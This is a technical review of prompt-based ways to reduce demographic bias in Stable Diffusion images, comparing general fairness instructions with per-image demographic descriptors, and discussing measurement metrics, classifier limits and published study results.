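# Prompt-based fairness interventions for Stable Diffusion: general fairness instructions and prompts tailored to each image

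## How Stable Diffusion responds to a prompt, and how group representation is measured

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. The first version came out in 2022. Researchers who study bias in generated images often test these models because anyone can download them and run them on a home computer with a decent graphics card.

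Stable Diffusion's bias appears when a prompt doesn't specify a demographic group. Given a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a CEO", the model usually generates an image of a white man. One kind of remedy changes the prompt and leaves the model as it is. A user can add a fairness instruction, which is a general phrase such as "please avoid gender bias", to every prompt. Or the user can write a tailored prompt for each image, with a descriptor such as "female" that names a group, so that half the prompts ask for a female CEO and half for a male one. Judging either remedy requires knowing how the model uses a prompt and how researchers measure which groups appear in the images.

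### From prompt to picture

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) divides image generation into three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent its meaning. A much larger network, the backbone, generates a matching image in compressed form, and a third component expands it into pixels.

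The backbone starts from random noise. At each step, as Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, explain, it estimates the noise in the current image z and subtracts a small amount of it:

z(t+1) = z(t) − ε(t)

After a few dozen steps a clean picture remains. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, a study that compares many ways of reducing bias, used 28. The prompt enters through the noise estimate, because the network takes the embeddings c as an input. On its own that input pulls rather weakly, so the software makes two estimates at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

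ε = ε(z) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

The number s is the guidance scale. At 1, the estimate made with the prompt is used unchanged; most bias studies use 7 or 7.5. Higher values tie the picture more closely to the prompt but reduce variety, so the setting can affect who appears. Bochernitsan, Barros and Kupssinskü (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Fairness-Utility Trade-offs*, varied it from 0 to 15 for that reason. Few other studies vary it, probably because of the computation required. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a direct audit needs a full run for every combination of prompt, guidance scale and seed.

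The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. Running the same prompt with the same seed and settings on the same machine reproduces the same picture. Changing the seed produces a different picture, and the person shown may well appear to belong to a different group.

The studies repeatedly use Stable Diffusion versions 1.5, 2.1, SDXL, 3 and 3.5. The difference that matters most for prompt-based interventions is the text encoder. Version 1.5 uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Version 2.1 replaces it with a larger model of the same type from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. SDXL uses both the original CLIP encoder and an even larger OpenCLIP encoder. Versions 3 and 3.5 keep that pair and add T5, a language model that Google trained on text alone. CLIP learned from captions and is better at recognizing which things a prompt mentions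 than at interpreting its grammar. T5 handles whole sentences better. A fairness instruction written as a full sentence might therefore work better in versions 3 and 3.5, while all five versions should handle a one-word descriptor without much difficulty.

Versions 3 and 3.5 also replace the noise estimate with a related quantity, the direction from noise to image. Smith and colleagues judge that this changes how the model generates images but not where bias enters.

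### Every image is a separate draw

When a user asks for twelve images, the software runs this process twelve times, each time starting from different noise. The runs may happen in parallel, but no information passes between them. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), a paper on automatic prompt rewriting, writes this as x ~ G(· | p). The prompt p determines the generator G's distribution of possible images, and each image x is one draw from it.

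Stable Diffusion generates each image independently, like separate tosses of a weighted coin. If "a photo of a CEO" yields a man 92 percent of the time, the twelfth image has a 92 percent chance of showing a man even when the first eleven all did. A human illustrator drawing twelve portraits could follow the request "make half of them women", but in a Stable Diffusion prompt that phrase can at most change the probability that each image shows a woman.

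If a general fairness instruction gave each image a 50 percent chance of showing a woman and a 50 percent chance of showing a man, a batch of 12 would split evenly only 23 percent of the time, and about one batch in seven would split 9 to 3 or worse. Tailored prompts avoid this variation because the user sets the count in advance, using "female" in six prompts and "male" in the other six. It remains uncertain whether each image shows the group named in its prompt.

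### What neutral prompts produce

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, gave neutral prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, SDXL and 3 Medium. They chose twenty occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female, wrote five prompts for each, and generated 20 images per prompt with each version. A face-analysis program classified 76.4 percent of the 8,000 images as men. The share was 77.0 percent for version 1.5, 77.3 percent for 2.1, 81.0 percent for SDXL and 70.1 percent for 3 Medium.

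Some of that is expected, since the list includes male-dominated jobs such as firefighter and mechanic. But men also made up 57.6 percent of the images for the ten historically female occupations. Women hold 48 percent of US science jobs in the official category the study used, but appeared in 1 to 18 percent of the "scientist" images, depending on the version. Women made up 31 percent of SDXL's hair stylists, compared with 92 percent in the workforce. Averaged over all twenty occupations, women's share of the images was lower than their share of the workforce by 20 percentage points in version 3 Medium and 31 in SDXL.

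The ranking of the versions is less reliable than the overall finding. Gupta and Brown ran every version at 512 by 512 pixels, but Stability AI designed SDXL and version 3 for about 1024 by 1024.

The results are also skewed by race. The same program labelled 59.1 percent of the faces white. In *EquiSteer* (2026), two people labelled each image, and the white share was 66 to 68 percent for SDXL and one other model, with Black and Indian faces between 0 and 8 percent. The samples were small (50 images per condition), but the human labels make faulty software an unlikely explanation for the skew.

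Men and light skin do not dominate every set of images, though. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) measured skin tone in images of 30 occupations generated with Realistic Vision, a photorealistic model based on Stable Diffusion. For high-status jobs, one light tone on a six-step scale accounted for 69 percent of the images and the two darkest tones for under 2 percent. For low-status jobs, the two darkest tones accounted for more than 48 percent. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt "a clear photo of a person" often produces mostly women.

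Small changes in wording can matter a good deal. In an early audit, *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for "a person cleaning" and got only faces with stereotypically feminine features. Gupta and Brown asked for "a cleaner" and got 80 to 92 percent men. The comparison is only rough, because the two studies used different sets of wordings and not all the same versions of the model, but it is a reason not to judge a remedy on a single phrase.

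Friedrich and colleagues looked for the source of the skew in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They found 1.83 million pictures of people at work in LAION-5B, the web-scraped collection behind the model, and for each of about 150 occupations compared the gender mix in those pictures with that in 250 generated images. The training pictures were already skewed. The generated images were further from an even split than the training pictures for 56 percent of the occupations, about as far for 22 percent, and closer for 22 percent. The model therefore does more than copy its data, but the researchers could not attribute the difference to one component.

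The text encoder plausibly contributes to this bias. The same study found that CLIP places pictures of men closer to pictures of engineering, and pictures of women closer to pictures of caregiving. This evidence is a little indirect because the study tested CLIP's image encoder, while Stable Diffusion uses its text encoder. However, the two encoders share an embedding space, so if "engineer" is already close to "man" there, the backbone receives biased input. Smith and colleagues add that the backbone tends to amplify any bias it receives, generating the most probable kind of person for a role.

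### Scoring a set of images

Nearly every study measures representation the same way. Researchers generate a set of images for each prompt, then run an attribute classifier, a program that labels each face with a perceived gender, race, age or skin tone. They compare each group's share with a target distribution, the mix they wanted.

How biased a set of images appears can depend on the target researchers choose for comparison. The firefighters in Gupta and Brown's images were 94 to 100 percent male. That is at most 8 percentage points from the US firefighter workforce, which is 92 percent male, but at least 44 points from an even split. Most work on prompts uses an even split as its target.

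Fu and colleagues summarise the shares in a fairness score, which they take from *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2021), by Christopher Teo and Ngai-Man Cheung. With k groups, and p_i for the share of group i, the score is

1 − ( Σ |p_i − 1/k| ) / ( 2(1 − 1/k) )

In the formula, half the sum of the deviations is the fraction of images that would have to change group to make the set even, and 1 − 1/k is that fraction in the worst case, when everyone belongs to one group. For example, if twelve images show 11 men and 1 woman, the deviations are 0.417 each and add up to 0.833. The denominator is 1, so the score is 0.167. Equivalently, five images would have to change, compared with six in the worst case, and 1 − 5/6 is 0.167. With 8 men and 4 women, two images would have to change, and the score is 0.667. With 6 of each, the score is 1. For two groups, the score is twice the share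 of the smaller group.

Two other measures are common. Normalised entropy, which Bochernitsan and colleagues use, is −Σ p_i log p_i divided by log k. It also runs from 0 (one group only) to 1 (perfectly even), though some papers report 1 minus this value and call it normalised divergence. Nizam and Davis use a squared alignment error, Σ (p_i − q_i)², where q_i is the target share of group i. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and higher scores are worse. This measure has the advantage of working with any target, whereas the other two measures, as written, assume an even split.

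| Split of 12 images | Fairness score (higher is better) | Normalised entropy (higher is better) | Squared alignment error, even target (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 11 to 1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 8 to 4 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 6 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An 8 to 4 split looks mediocre by the first measure and close to perfect by the other two. Entropy rises most steeply when a missing group first appears, which is roughly why Chen and colleagues prefer it, since they want a measure that penalizes a model for dropping a group altogether. Squared error shrinks quickly near the target, so a small error can still reflect a clear imbalance. With three skin-tone groups, a set that is 46 percent light, 33 percent medium and 21 percent dark has an error of only 0.03.

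Small batches also bias the fairness score downward. Fu and colleagues generated twelve images per prompt. On batches of that size, a model that gave men and women exactly even odds would average about 0.77 rather than 1, because chance can push a batch's score below 1 but never above it. Twelve images cannot divide evenly among their five race groups, so the highest possible score for race is 0.875, and a model with even odds would average about 0.70. Averaging over a hundred occupations, as they did, reduces the noise but does not remove this shortfall.

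Scores are also hard to compare between studies, and are most informative when compared within the same experiment. With neutral prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.167 on gender in Fu and colleagues' study, which corresponds to one face in twelve from the rarer gender, and 0.193 on race. In Gupta and Brown's study, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium scored about 0.42 on gender when converted to the same scale. The two studies used different occupations, prompt wordings and batch sizes.

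Papers on bias usually report image quality as well, in case a remedy spoils the pictures:

- CLIPScore is the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the image and its embedding of the prompt, so higher means a closer match to the text.
- FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better.
- MUSIQ is a model trained on human ratings that scores the look of a single image without a reference picture, and higher is better.

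### What the classifiers cannot tell

All of these scores depend on the labels. The labels usually come from DeepFace and FairFace, which are open face-analysis programs, or from CLIP or a newer vision-language model that picks each label from a list of options.

DeepFace and FairFace classify faces only as male or female. They assign one of these labels even to a face that most viewers would call androgynous, so researchers cannot use them to check whether a prompt for non-binary people worked. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their 2023 preprint, *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, and add that they cannot guarantee that FairFace is free of bias.

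Race is harder to measure, because a generated face has no ancestry to check a label against. The classifier's label is a guess based on appearance, and the list of possible labels varies between papers. Fu and colleagues use five groups, leaving out Indian, while Bochernitsan and colleagues use four and include it. Nizam and Davis choose not to infer race from faces and instead measure skin tone from the colour of the facial region. Skin tone is easier to define, but lighting and artistic style distort the measurement.

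Classifier errors also affect the measurement. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) shows that even a classifier with high accuracy can distort the measured shares considerably, because the distortion depends on the accuracy for each group and not only on the average. Suppose a classifier labels every man correctly but only 90 percent of women. Its average accuracy is 95 percent, and it measures a perfectly balanced set as 45 percent female. A second classifier that is right about 95 percent of each gender measures the same set correctly, but it measures a set with no women as 5 percent female, which raises the fairness score from 0 to 0.10. Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace by hand on 50 of their images and agreed with it on 48. That level of agreement is enough to establish a 76 percent male majority but not to settle a difference of a few points.

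Some images have no usable face, because the person has turned away or the picture came out badly. Nizam and Davis discarded such images, which made up fewer than 2 percent of the total. Other studies let the classifier label them anyway. In a test of version 2.1, *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) found that 38 of 570 images had no face fit to label, and DeepFace had apparently labeled 18 of those white. Gupta and Brown write that DeepFace found a face in every image, but they had made face detection optional, so the program would return a label even if it found no face.

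When an image shows several people, researchers must decide how to count them. Fu and colleagues count every face, so one crowded image can outweigh several portraits. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting their prompts to one person. Most of the evidence on prompts comes from portraits of a single worker facing the camera, and it provides little information about images of street scenes or meetings.

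## Adding a general fairness instruction to the prompt

Adding a fairness instruction is the easiest way to change who appears in a set of images. The user appends one sentence to a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" and generates all the images from the combined text. The user does not have to choose a group for any image, and the same sentence can follow almost any prompt. Papers that compare methods call this an ethical intervention, Interven or ForcePrompt.

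### Wordings

In *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) phrased the instruction as a condition. They followed "a photo of a doctor" with "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender", or with the shorter "if all genders can be a doctor", and wrote matching versions for skin colour. For pictures of weddings they used "from diverse cultures" and "from different cultures". They avoided words describing people's appearance to test whether ethical advice alone would change the images.

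Later wordings are more direct. Fu and colleagues add "Please avoid gender bias" to prompts for Stable Diffusion 3. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) appends "from diverse gender / racial groups". *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer command that tells the model to show one person, "ensure diversity across gender and ethnicity across the batch", and avoid stereotypes.

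### Why one instruction cannot allocate groups

Stable Diffusion cannot follow the phrase "across the batch" because it generates each image independently. An instruction can change the odds that each image shows a woman or a man, but it cannot guarantee that a batch of twelve will have six of each.

Even getting the odds right is hard, because the same instruction has to suit every role. If an instruction multiplies the odds of a woman appearing by 11.5, a CEO prompt that starts at 8 percent women reaches an even split, but a nurse prompt that starts at 90 percent women reaches 99 percent. To help with both, the instruction would have to raise the odds for CEOs and lower them for nurses, which would require the model to identify the group missing from its usual output. And because the odds shift by the same amount for every image, too large a shift makes the whole batch uniform again, this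 time with the other group.

A picture of several people is a partial exception, because the model generates all the faces together and a phrase like "from diverse racial groups" can affect the mix. Wan and colleagues tested this by asking Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for pictures of the people who took part in particular historical events, where a more varied mix is often wrong. They then checked whether each picture correctly included or left out each of seven racial groups. Stable Diffusion's accuracy was 63.7 percent without an instruction, 60.8 percent with the "irrespective" wording and 58.6 percent with "from diverse racial groups". DALL·E 3's accuracy fell further, from 64.9 percent to about 56.5 percent with either wording.

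If a user adds a fairness instruction to every prompt, it will also reach prompts where it does harm. Google had a similar problem publicly in February 2024. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google suspended image generation in Gemini after the system, designed to promote diversity, produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes.

### Requests and negations

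The other limit is the text encoder. CLIP learned from captions that describe what is in a picture and seldom make requests or mention what is absent. *Not Just What's There* (2026) describes CLIP's handling of text as close to a bag of words, in that the encoder registers which words occur but largely ignores how the sentence joins them. According to a count the paper cites, at most 0.7 percent of the training captions contain negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "a plain blue shirt with no logos", where models of this type typically miss the "no".

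"Avoid stereotypes" and "please avoid gender bias" are also negations in meaning, though not in grammar. An encoder with this weakness may well give "avoid stereotypes" an embedding close to that of "stereotypes". This is an inference, since none of these papers tested fairness instructions, but there is some evidence that the encoder's weakness affects the generated images. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that image generators with the original CLIP encoder often fail to respect negation, and that replacing it with a version trained on negated captions helps. *TNG-CLIP* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for whether generators leave out objects that a prompt excludes, also reports a benefit from a retrained encoder.

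The T5 encoder in Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 should handle a fairness instruction somewhat better. But even if it represents the instruction accurately, the backbone has had little chance to learn how to render it. The backbone was trained on captioned pictures, and few captions on the web can have included an instruction to avoid gender bias.

### ENTIGEN, the first benchmark

Bansal and colleagues' benchmark, ENTIGEN, has 246 prompts covering 25 professions, 8 objects a person might wear, and 3 wedding subjects. They ran the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on two small open models, minDALL·E and DALL·E-mini. For each neutral prompt, they wrote several versions with a fairness instruction, plus control versions with moral advice unrelated to gender, skin colour or culture, such as "if honesty is the best policy".

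Their diversity score runs in the opposite direction to the fairness score, so lower is better. For gender it is

Σ |men − women| / Σ (men + women)

where the sums run over professions, and "men" and "women" are the numbers of images showing each. A score of 0 means an even split in every profession, and 1 means that every profession shows only one gender. Because the formula takes the absolute difference within each profession, male police officers cannot cancel out female nurses. Adding 1 to the score and halving the result gives the average share of the majority gender, so 0.84 corresponds to about 92 percent.

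CLIP labelled the gender of the people in all the images. Human annotators, three to an image, labelled a small selection. These are the results for Stable Diffusion and professions:

| Text added to "a photo of a [X]" | Gender, CLIP labels | Gender, human labels | Skin colour, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| if all individuals can be a [X] irrespective of their gender | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
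| if all genders can be a [X] | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| if all individuals can be a [X] irrespective of their skin color | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| if all skin color can be a [X] | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| if honesty is the best policy | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| if compassion is the basis of morality | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The CLIP column is the stronger evidence because it covers all 25 professions. The two gender instructions lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.71 and 0.66, which means the majority gender fell from about 92 percent of images to 86 and 83 percent. This is an improvement, but still far from an even split. The controls did not lower the score. However, the instructions about skin colour, which do not mention gender, lowered it about half as much as the gender instructions did. Part of the effect may therefore come from adding any clause about what everyone can be, even one that doesn't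 mention gender.

The human ratings are much weaker evidence because they cover only two professions, police officer and doctor. With nine images per prompt, each score rests on about 18 images, and changing the gender of one image moves the score by about 0.11. The fall from 0.82 to 0.68 is only slightly larger than that. The best gender score in the column, 0.53, is for "if honesty is the best policy", which should have had no effect. The most likely explanation is chance, and if chance can produce a drop of 0.29, the smaller drops for the actual instructions are very weak evidence that they work. The same pair of human scores, 0.82 and 0.68, also appears in the paper's tables for Stable Diffusion's pictures of people wearing things, so one of the pairs may be a copying error.

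The instruction also reduced image quality. Annotators counted how many of the nine images for each profession showed a recognisable person and matched the prompt. The average was 8.5 with the neutral prompt, 3 with "irrespective of their gender" and 3.5 with the skin-colour version. For objects such as scarves and suits, the gender instruction caused only a small fall, from 7.3 to 6.3. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the instruction often produced several people in one picture, so the annotators could not assign a gender. The words "all individuals" could easily cause this if the encoder captures them but not the condition that follows. The diversity score excludes such pictures, so the human scores for the instructed prompts are based on even fewer images than the nominal 18.

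"From diverse cultures" did much better. For brides, grooms and weddings, it lowered Stable Diffusion's score for Western versus non-Western scenes from 0.92 to 0.33 with no loss of quality, while "from different cultures" reached 0.60 and the controls stayed at 0.82 and 0.92. The sample is again small, at three subjects, but the difference has a plausible explanation. In caption collections of the kind used for the two smaller models, "culture" appeared alongside "Indian" 394 times, "Chinese" 322 times and "Western" 75 times, so the word is associated with images that are more often non-Western. "Irrespective of their gender" appeared once. An instruction probably works best when it resembles a caption, and "from diverse cultures" is close to a descriptor.

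That explanation is incomplete, because "irrespective of their gender" had an effect despite its near absence from the captions. When the researchers removed it from DALL·E-mini's prompts, the original bias came back. The phrase could also reverse the bias. DALL·E-mini began to show men wearing makeup, and Stable Diffusion drew more women than men as police officers.

Bansal and colleagues warn in their limitations section that models may not respond reliably to such instructions, and say they are not arguing that the instructions are an effective remedy in practice. Later papers still use the method as a standard baseline. In *EmergencyBias* (August 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues compared against an ENTIGEN-style instruction when they tried to reduce differences in how often men and women appear as helpers in emergency scenes. A method that adjusts the prompt's embedding outperformed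 the instruction on both models they tried, neither of which was a version of Stable Diffusion.

### Overcorrection

Raza and colleagues compared neutral and instructed prompts on five models: DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4, FLUX.1-dev, Grok-2 Image and SDXL Turbo, a fast variant of SDXL that needs only a few steps per image. They used five occupations and generated 10 images for each combination of model, occupation and prompt, about 500 in all. People labelled the images, which avoids the usual doubts about attribute classifiers. The results for SDXL Turbo were extreme:

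| Occupation | Women, neutral prompt | Women, with instruction | Race, neutral prompt | Race, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 0% | 60% | All White | Half Asian, half Black |
| Nurse | 100% | 100% | All White | All Black |
| Software engineer | 0% | 30% | 20% Asian, 50% Black, 30% White | All Black |
| Teacher | 100% | 100% | All White | All Asian |
| Athlete | 0% | 100% | All Black | All Black |

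With the fairness instruction added, the generated athletes went from all men to all women, and the nurses from all White to all Black. Researchers call this replacement of one uniform group with another overcorrection. The fairness score for the gender of athletes is 0 both before and after. Pooling the occupations would hide the problem on race, because the images generated with the instruction include many Asian and Black people, but which of the two groups appears depends almost entirely on the occupation. No White person appears in any of the five sets generated with the instruction.

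The gender results are also consistent with the instruction shifting images in only one direction, toward women. It raised the share of women wherever there was room to raise it, but had no effect for nurses and teachers, where the missing group was men.

Ten images can support some of these findings but not all. If none of ten images shows a woman, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate still extends to 31 percent. A switch from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10 is far too large to be chance, so the reversals for athletes and nurses are real, at least for those prompts and settings. The rise from 0 to 6 women among CEOs is fairly convincing on its own, since a gap that large would occur about one time in ninety if the instruction did nothing, but the study makes 50 such comparisons across gender and race. The rise from 0 to 3 among software engineers would happen by chance about one time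 in five. Raza and colleagues ran no significance tests and call the work a pilot.

The researchers also ran SDXL Turbo at 1024 by 1024 pixels, although it works best at 512 by 512. They fixed the seed for the open models but do not explain how they varied the noise within a set of ten. Some of the uniformity may be specific to this fast variant of SDXL and may not appear in the ordinary version.

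The instruction does not look much more dependable with the other four models. Across all 25 pairs of model and occupation, the share of women moved closer to an even split in 8, moved further away in 8 (in one case by a single point), and stayed equally far from it in 9. With Grok-2, both CEOs and software engineers went from no women to all women. With FLUX.1-dev, the share of women among CEOs fell from 56 percent to 33. With Imagen 4, the share among nurses fell from 100 percent to 40, which is the sort of change the instruction was meant to produce, but the share among athletes rose from 40 percent to 100.

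Unusually, 70 percent of the CEOs that DALL·E 3 generated under the neutral prompt were women. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) also found that DALL·E 3 favoured women, and suggests that this is because OpenAI changes prompts before the model receives them. If so, the "neutral" prompts already included a hidden instruction, and the test measured the effect of adding a second one. A user who runs Stable Diffusion at home doesn't have this complication.

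### Image models built on language models

Some newer image models use a full language model where Stable Diffusion uses CLIP or T5, and they will probably respond differently to an instruction. Developers train language models to follow requests like "show a range of people". Language models have also learned a lot about who usually does which job, which could help them identify the missing group or could strengthen the stereotype.

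In *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models in which the language model itself generates the image, piece by piece. They generated 160 images for each of 50 occupations and measured the gap between the shares of men and women, which can be read the same way as ENTIGEN's score. On VILA-U, a prompt that explicitly asked for diversity cut the gap from 0.89 to 0.56, lowering the majority gender's share from about 94 percent to 78. That is a larger drop than Stable Diffusion's in ENTIGEN. The same prompt barely changed the race score, which was 0.49 compared with 0.48. When the prompt targeted gender and race together, the race score fell to 0.33 and the gender gap to 0.59, so it seems that the instruction has to name the attribute. On a second model, TokenFlow, prompting reduced the gender gap only from 0.84 to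 0.69.

Other systems use a language model to process the prompt but keep a separate image generator. In these systems, the developer places a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before the user's prompt. Qwen-Image's default system prompt is an instruction to describe colour, shape, size, texture and similar details. The language model turns both texts into an embedding, which the image generator uses to produce the image. Stable Diffusion has no system prompt because its encoders convert only the text of the user's prompt.

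*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) found that such systems were on average more biased than Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, and that the default system prompt was partly responsible. Removing it weakened the gender associations in the embeddings of neutral prompts. When the researchers had the language model write out its interpretation of a neutral prompt, it often added gendered words, and the demographic details in the text matched those in the generated image 64 percent of the time.

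The paper then tests replacing the system prompt with a fairness instruction. One version uses the same text for every user prompt. The paper's own method, FairPro, writes a new instruction each time. It gives the language model the user's prompt, asks what stereotypes might emerge, and has the model write a system prompt that counters them while keeping any attribute the user specified. For "a female data engineer", the gender should stay fixed while age and ethnicity vary. The bias scores below are for 256 neutral occupation prompts with ten images each, averaged over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. Lower is better, and 1 is the worst possible.

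| System prompt | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed instruction made both models slightly worse. The increase in score is small enough that another run might reverse it, but there is no sign of a benefit, even with language models that can certainly parse the request. Adapting the instruction to the role did help. Two partial versions of FairPro support this reading. Without access to the user's prompt, the method scored 0.849 and 0.842, barely better than the default. With the prompt but without the step of reasoning about stereotypes, it scored 0.823 and 0.816.

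FairPro adds about 1.6 seconds per prompt, and on SANA 1.5 it slightly reduced the match between image and text, from 0.275 to 0.262. Bias remains high, at 0.746 and 0.804. Using only ten images per prompt inflates these scores somewhat, but a perfectly balanced generator would average roughly 0.3 on a sample that small. FairPro writes its instruction for the prompt as a whole, so it cannot allocate groups across a batch either.

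## Assigning a demographic descriptor to each image

With tailored prompts, the user decides which group each image should show before generating any of them. To get six women and six men in a batch of twelve, the user writes "a female CEO" in six prompts and "a male CEO" in the other six.

Fu and colleagues call this method FairPrompt. Shrestha, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *FairRAG*, call it TextAug, short for text augmentation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ITI-GEN*, call it hard prompt searching.

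### Choosing groups and a target

The user first chooses which attributes to control. Any attribute left out stays at the model's default, so a batch of CEO images split evenly by gender may still show only white people.

Each attribute then needs a list of groups. Fu and colleagues use two genders and five racial groups (Asian, Black, Latino Hispanic, Middle Eastern and white). In a supplementary experiment, they also use three age bands (young, middle-aged and elderly). *FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) gives male, female and non-binary as an example list for gender.

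The next step is to choose a target distribution. The usual choice is equal shares, which need no outside data and match the assumption built into the fairness score. Equal shares are less neutral than they look, because they depend on the list of groups. Asian people get a fifth of the images with Fu and colleagues' five racial groups, but would get two sevenths with FairFace's seven, which separate East Asian from Southeast Asian.

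Descriptors can be assigned in the proportions found in labour statistics, so that the images reflect the actual workforce. Image models tend to exaggerate real imbalances, so even matching the real shares would make the output less skewed. Sakurai and Sato describe this option but object that the real shares are not inherently fair, because unequal access to education and discrimination at work helped produce them. The user also has to pick a country and a year, and for many prompts no relevant statistics exist. Arrest records exist for "a person suspected of a crime", but Nizam and Davis decline to use them because they reflect policing patterns. They use equal shares of six skin types instead.

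A user can also choose a target between the real shares and equal shares. Nizam and Davis average the two. For US firefighters, 8 percent of whom are women, that gives a target of 29 percent women. Sakurai and Sato raise each real share to the power 1/T and rescale the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the targets equal the real shares, and as T grows they approach an even split. At T = 2 the target for firefighters is 23 percent women.

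Finally, the user can set any target. Friedrich and colleagues argue that an advertiser might reasonably over-represent a group for a time to draw attention to discrimination against it, or shift the proportions gradually so that people get used to them. A user could also leave a group out entirely, a risk that Nizam and Davis acknowledge. They argue that people can at least inspect a stated target, unlike the unstated choice behind a neutral prompt's default mix.

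### From shares to numbers of images

If group i has target share q_i and the batch has N images, Nizam and Davis give the group

N_i = round(q_i N)

images. If the rounded numbers do not add up to N, they adjust some of them by one, for example by giving leftover images to the groups with the largest fractional parts.

For twelve images of CEOs and two genders, the rule assigns six images to each gender. For five racial groups, it gives 12/5 = 2.4 images each, which rounds down to 2 and leaves two images over. The fractional parts are all equal, so the user has to choose which two groups get a third image. Choosing them at random for each batch avoids favouring the same groups every time.

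Controlling gender and race together produces ten intersectional groups, such as Asian women and Black men. Twelve images cannot divide evenly among ten groups, so two groups appear twice and the others once. The best possible fairness score over the ten groups is therefore 0.85. But if the two extra images go to one woman and one man of different races, each attribute on its own is as even as it can be:

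| | Asian | Black | Latino Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Men | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The user needs to allocate the combinations, not each attribute separately. If a user listed six women and then six men, and assigned race down the list in the order of the table's columns, every woman would be Asian or Black and every man would be Latino, Middle Eastern or white. The totals for gender and race would be the same as above, so neither single-attribute score would reveal the problem.

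Targets based on statistics bring other difficulties. In an example from Nizam and Davis, a language model looked up the racial mix of doctors and returned 55.2 percent white, 19.7 percent Asian, 5.8 percent Black and 19.3 percent other. In a batch of twelve, that rounds to 7 white, 2 Asian, 1 Black and 2 other. The user has to name actual groups for the last two images, because "a doctor who is other" is not a usable description for an image model. Rounding also drops any group with a share under about 4 percent from a batch of twelve, and that group may never appear if the user applies the same rule to every batch.

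### Writing and running the prompts

A template turns each allocation into text. Published templates differ mainly in where they put the descriptor:

| Source | Example of a tailored prompt |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' baseline | "a headshot of a woman" |
| Nizam and Davis | "a doctor who is Asian" or "a doctor with dark skin" |
| Sakurai and Sato | "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary" |
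| Shrestha and colleagues | "Photo of a doctor. This person is 55-year old, dark-skinned, female" |

A prompt with the descriptor next to the noun reads most like a caption, which probably suits the CLIP encoder. However, this placement requires a suitable noun, and Friedrich and colleagues point out that finding the right place for the word is difficult, especially when the bias in a prompt is only implicit. Adding the descriptor at the end avoids that problem, and a program can do it without analysing the sentence.

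Shrestha and colleagues' template specifies age, skin tone and gender together. Age is the midpoint of one of six bands, so people in their twenties become "25-year old". Skin tone has three wordings (light-skinned, medium skin colored and dark-skinned) and gender has two. This makes 36 combinations, so a batch of twelve images can include at most a third of them.

The descriptors should match the groups the researcher later counts. Shrestha and colleagues write three skin tones into their prompts but score the images on a ten-point scale. If each of the three descriptors always produced the same tone on that scale, normalised entropy for skin tone could not exceed 0.48, even if the model followed every prompt. It would be hard to word finer distinctions. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary language lacks clear terms for the steps of a skin-tone scale, which is one reason they developed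 a method that learns each category from example photographs instead.

Nizam and Davis have a different mismatch, because they measure skin tone but often write race into their occupation prompts to match the racial categories in labour statistics. They acknowledge that race and skin tone do not correspond one to one. Their data can therefore show whether a target moved skin tones in the expected direction, but not how often "a doctor who is Asian" produced someone who looks Asian.

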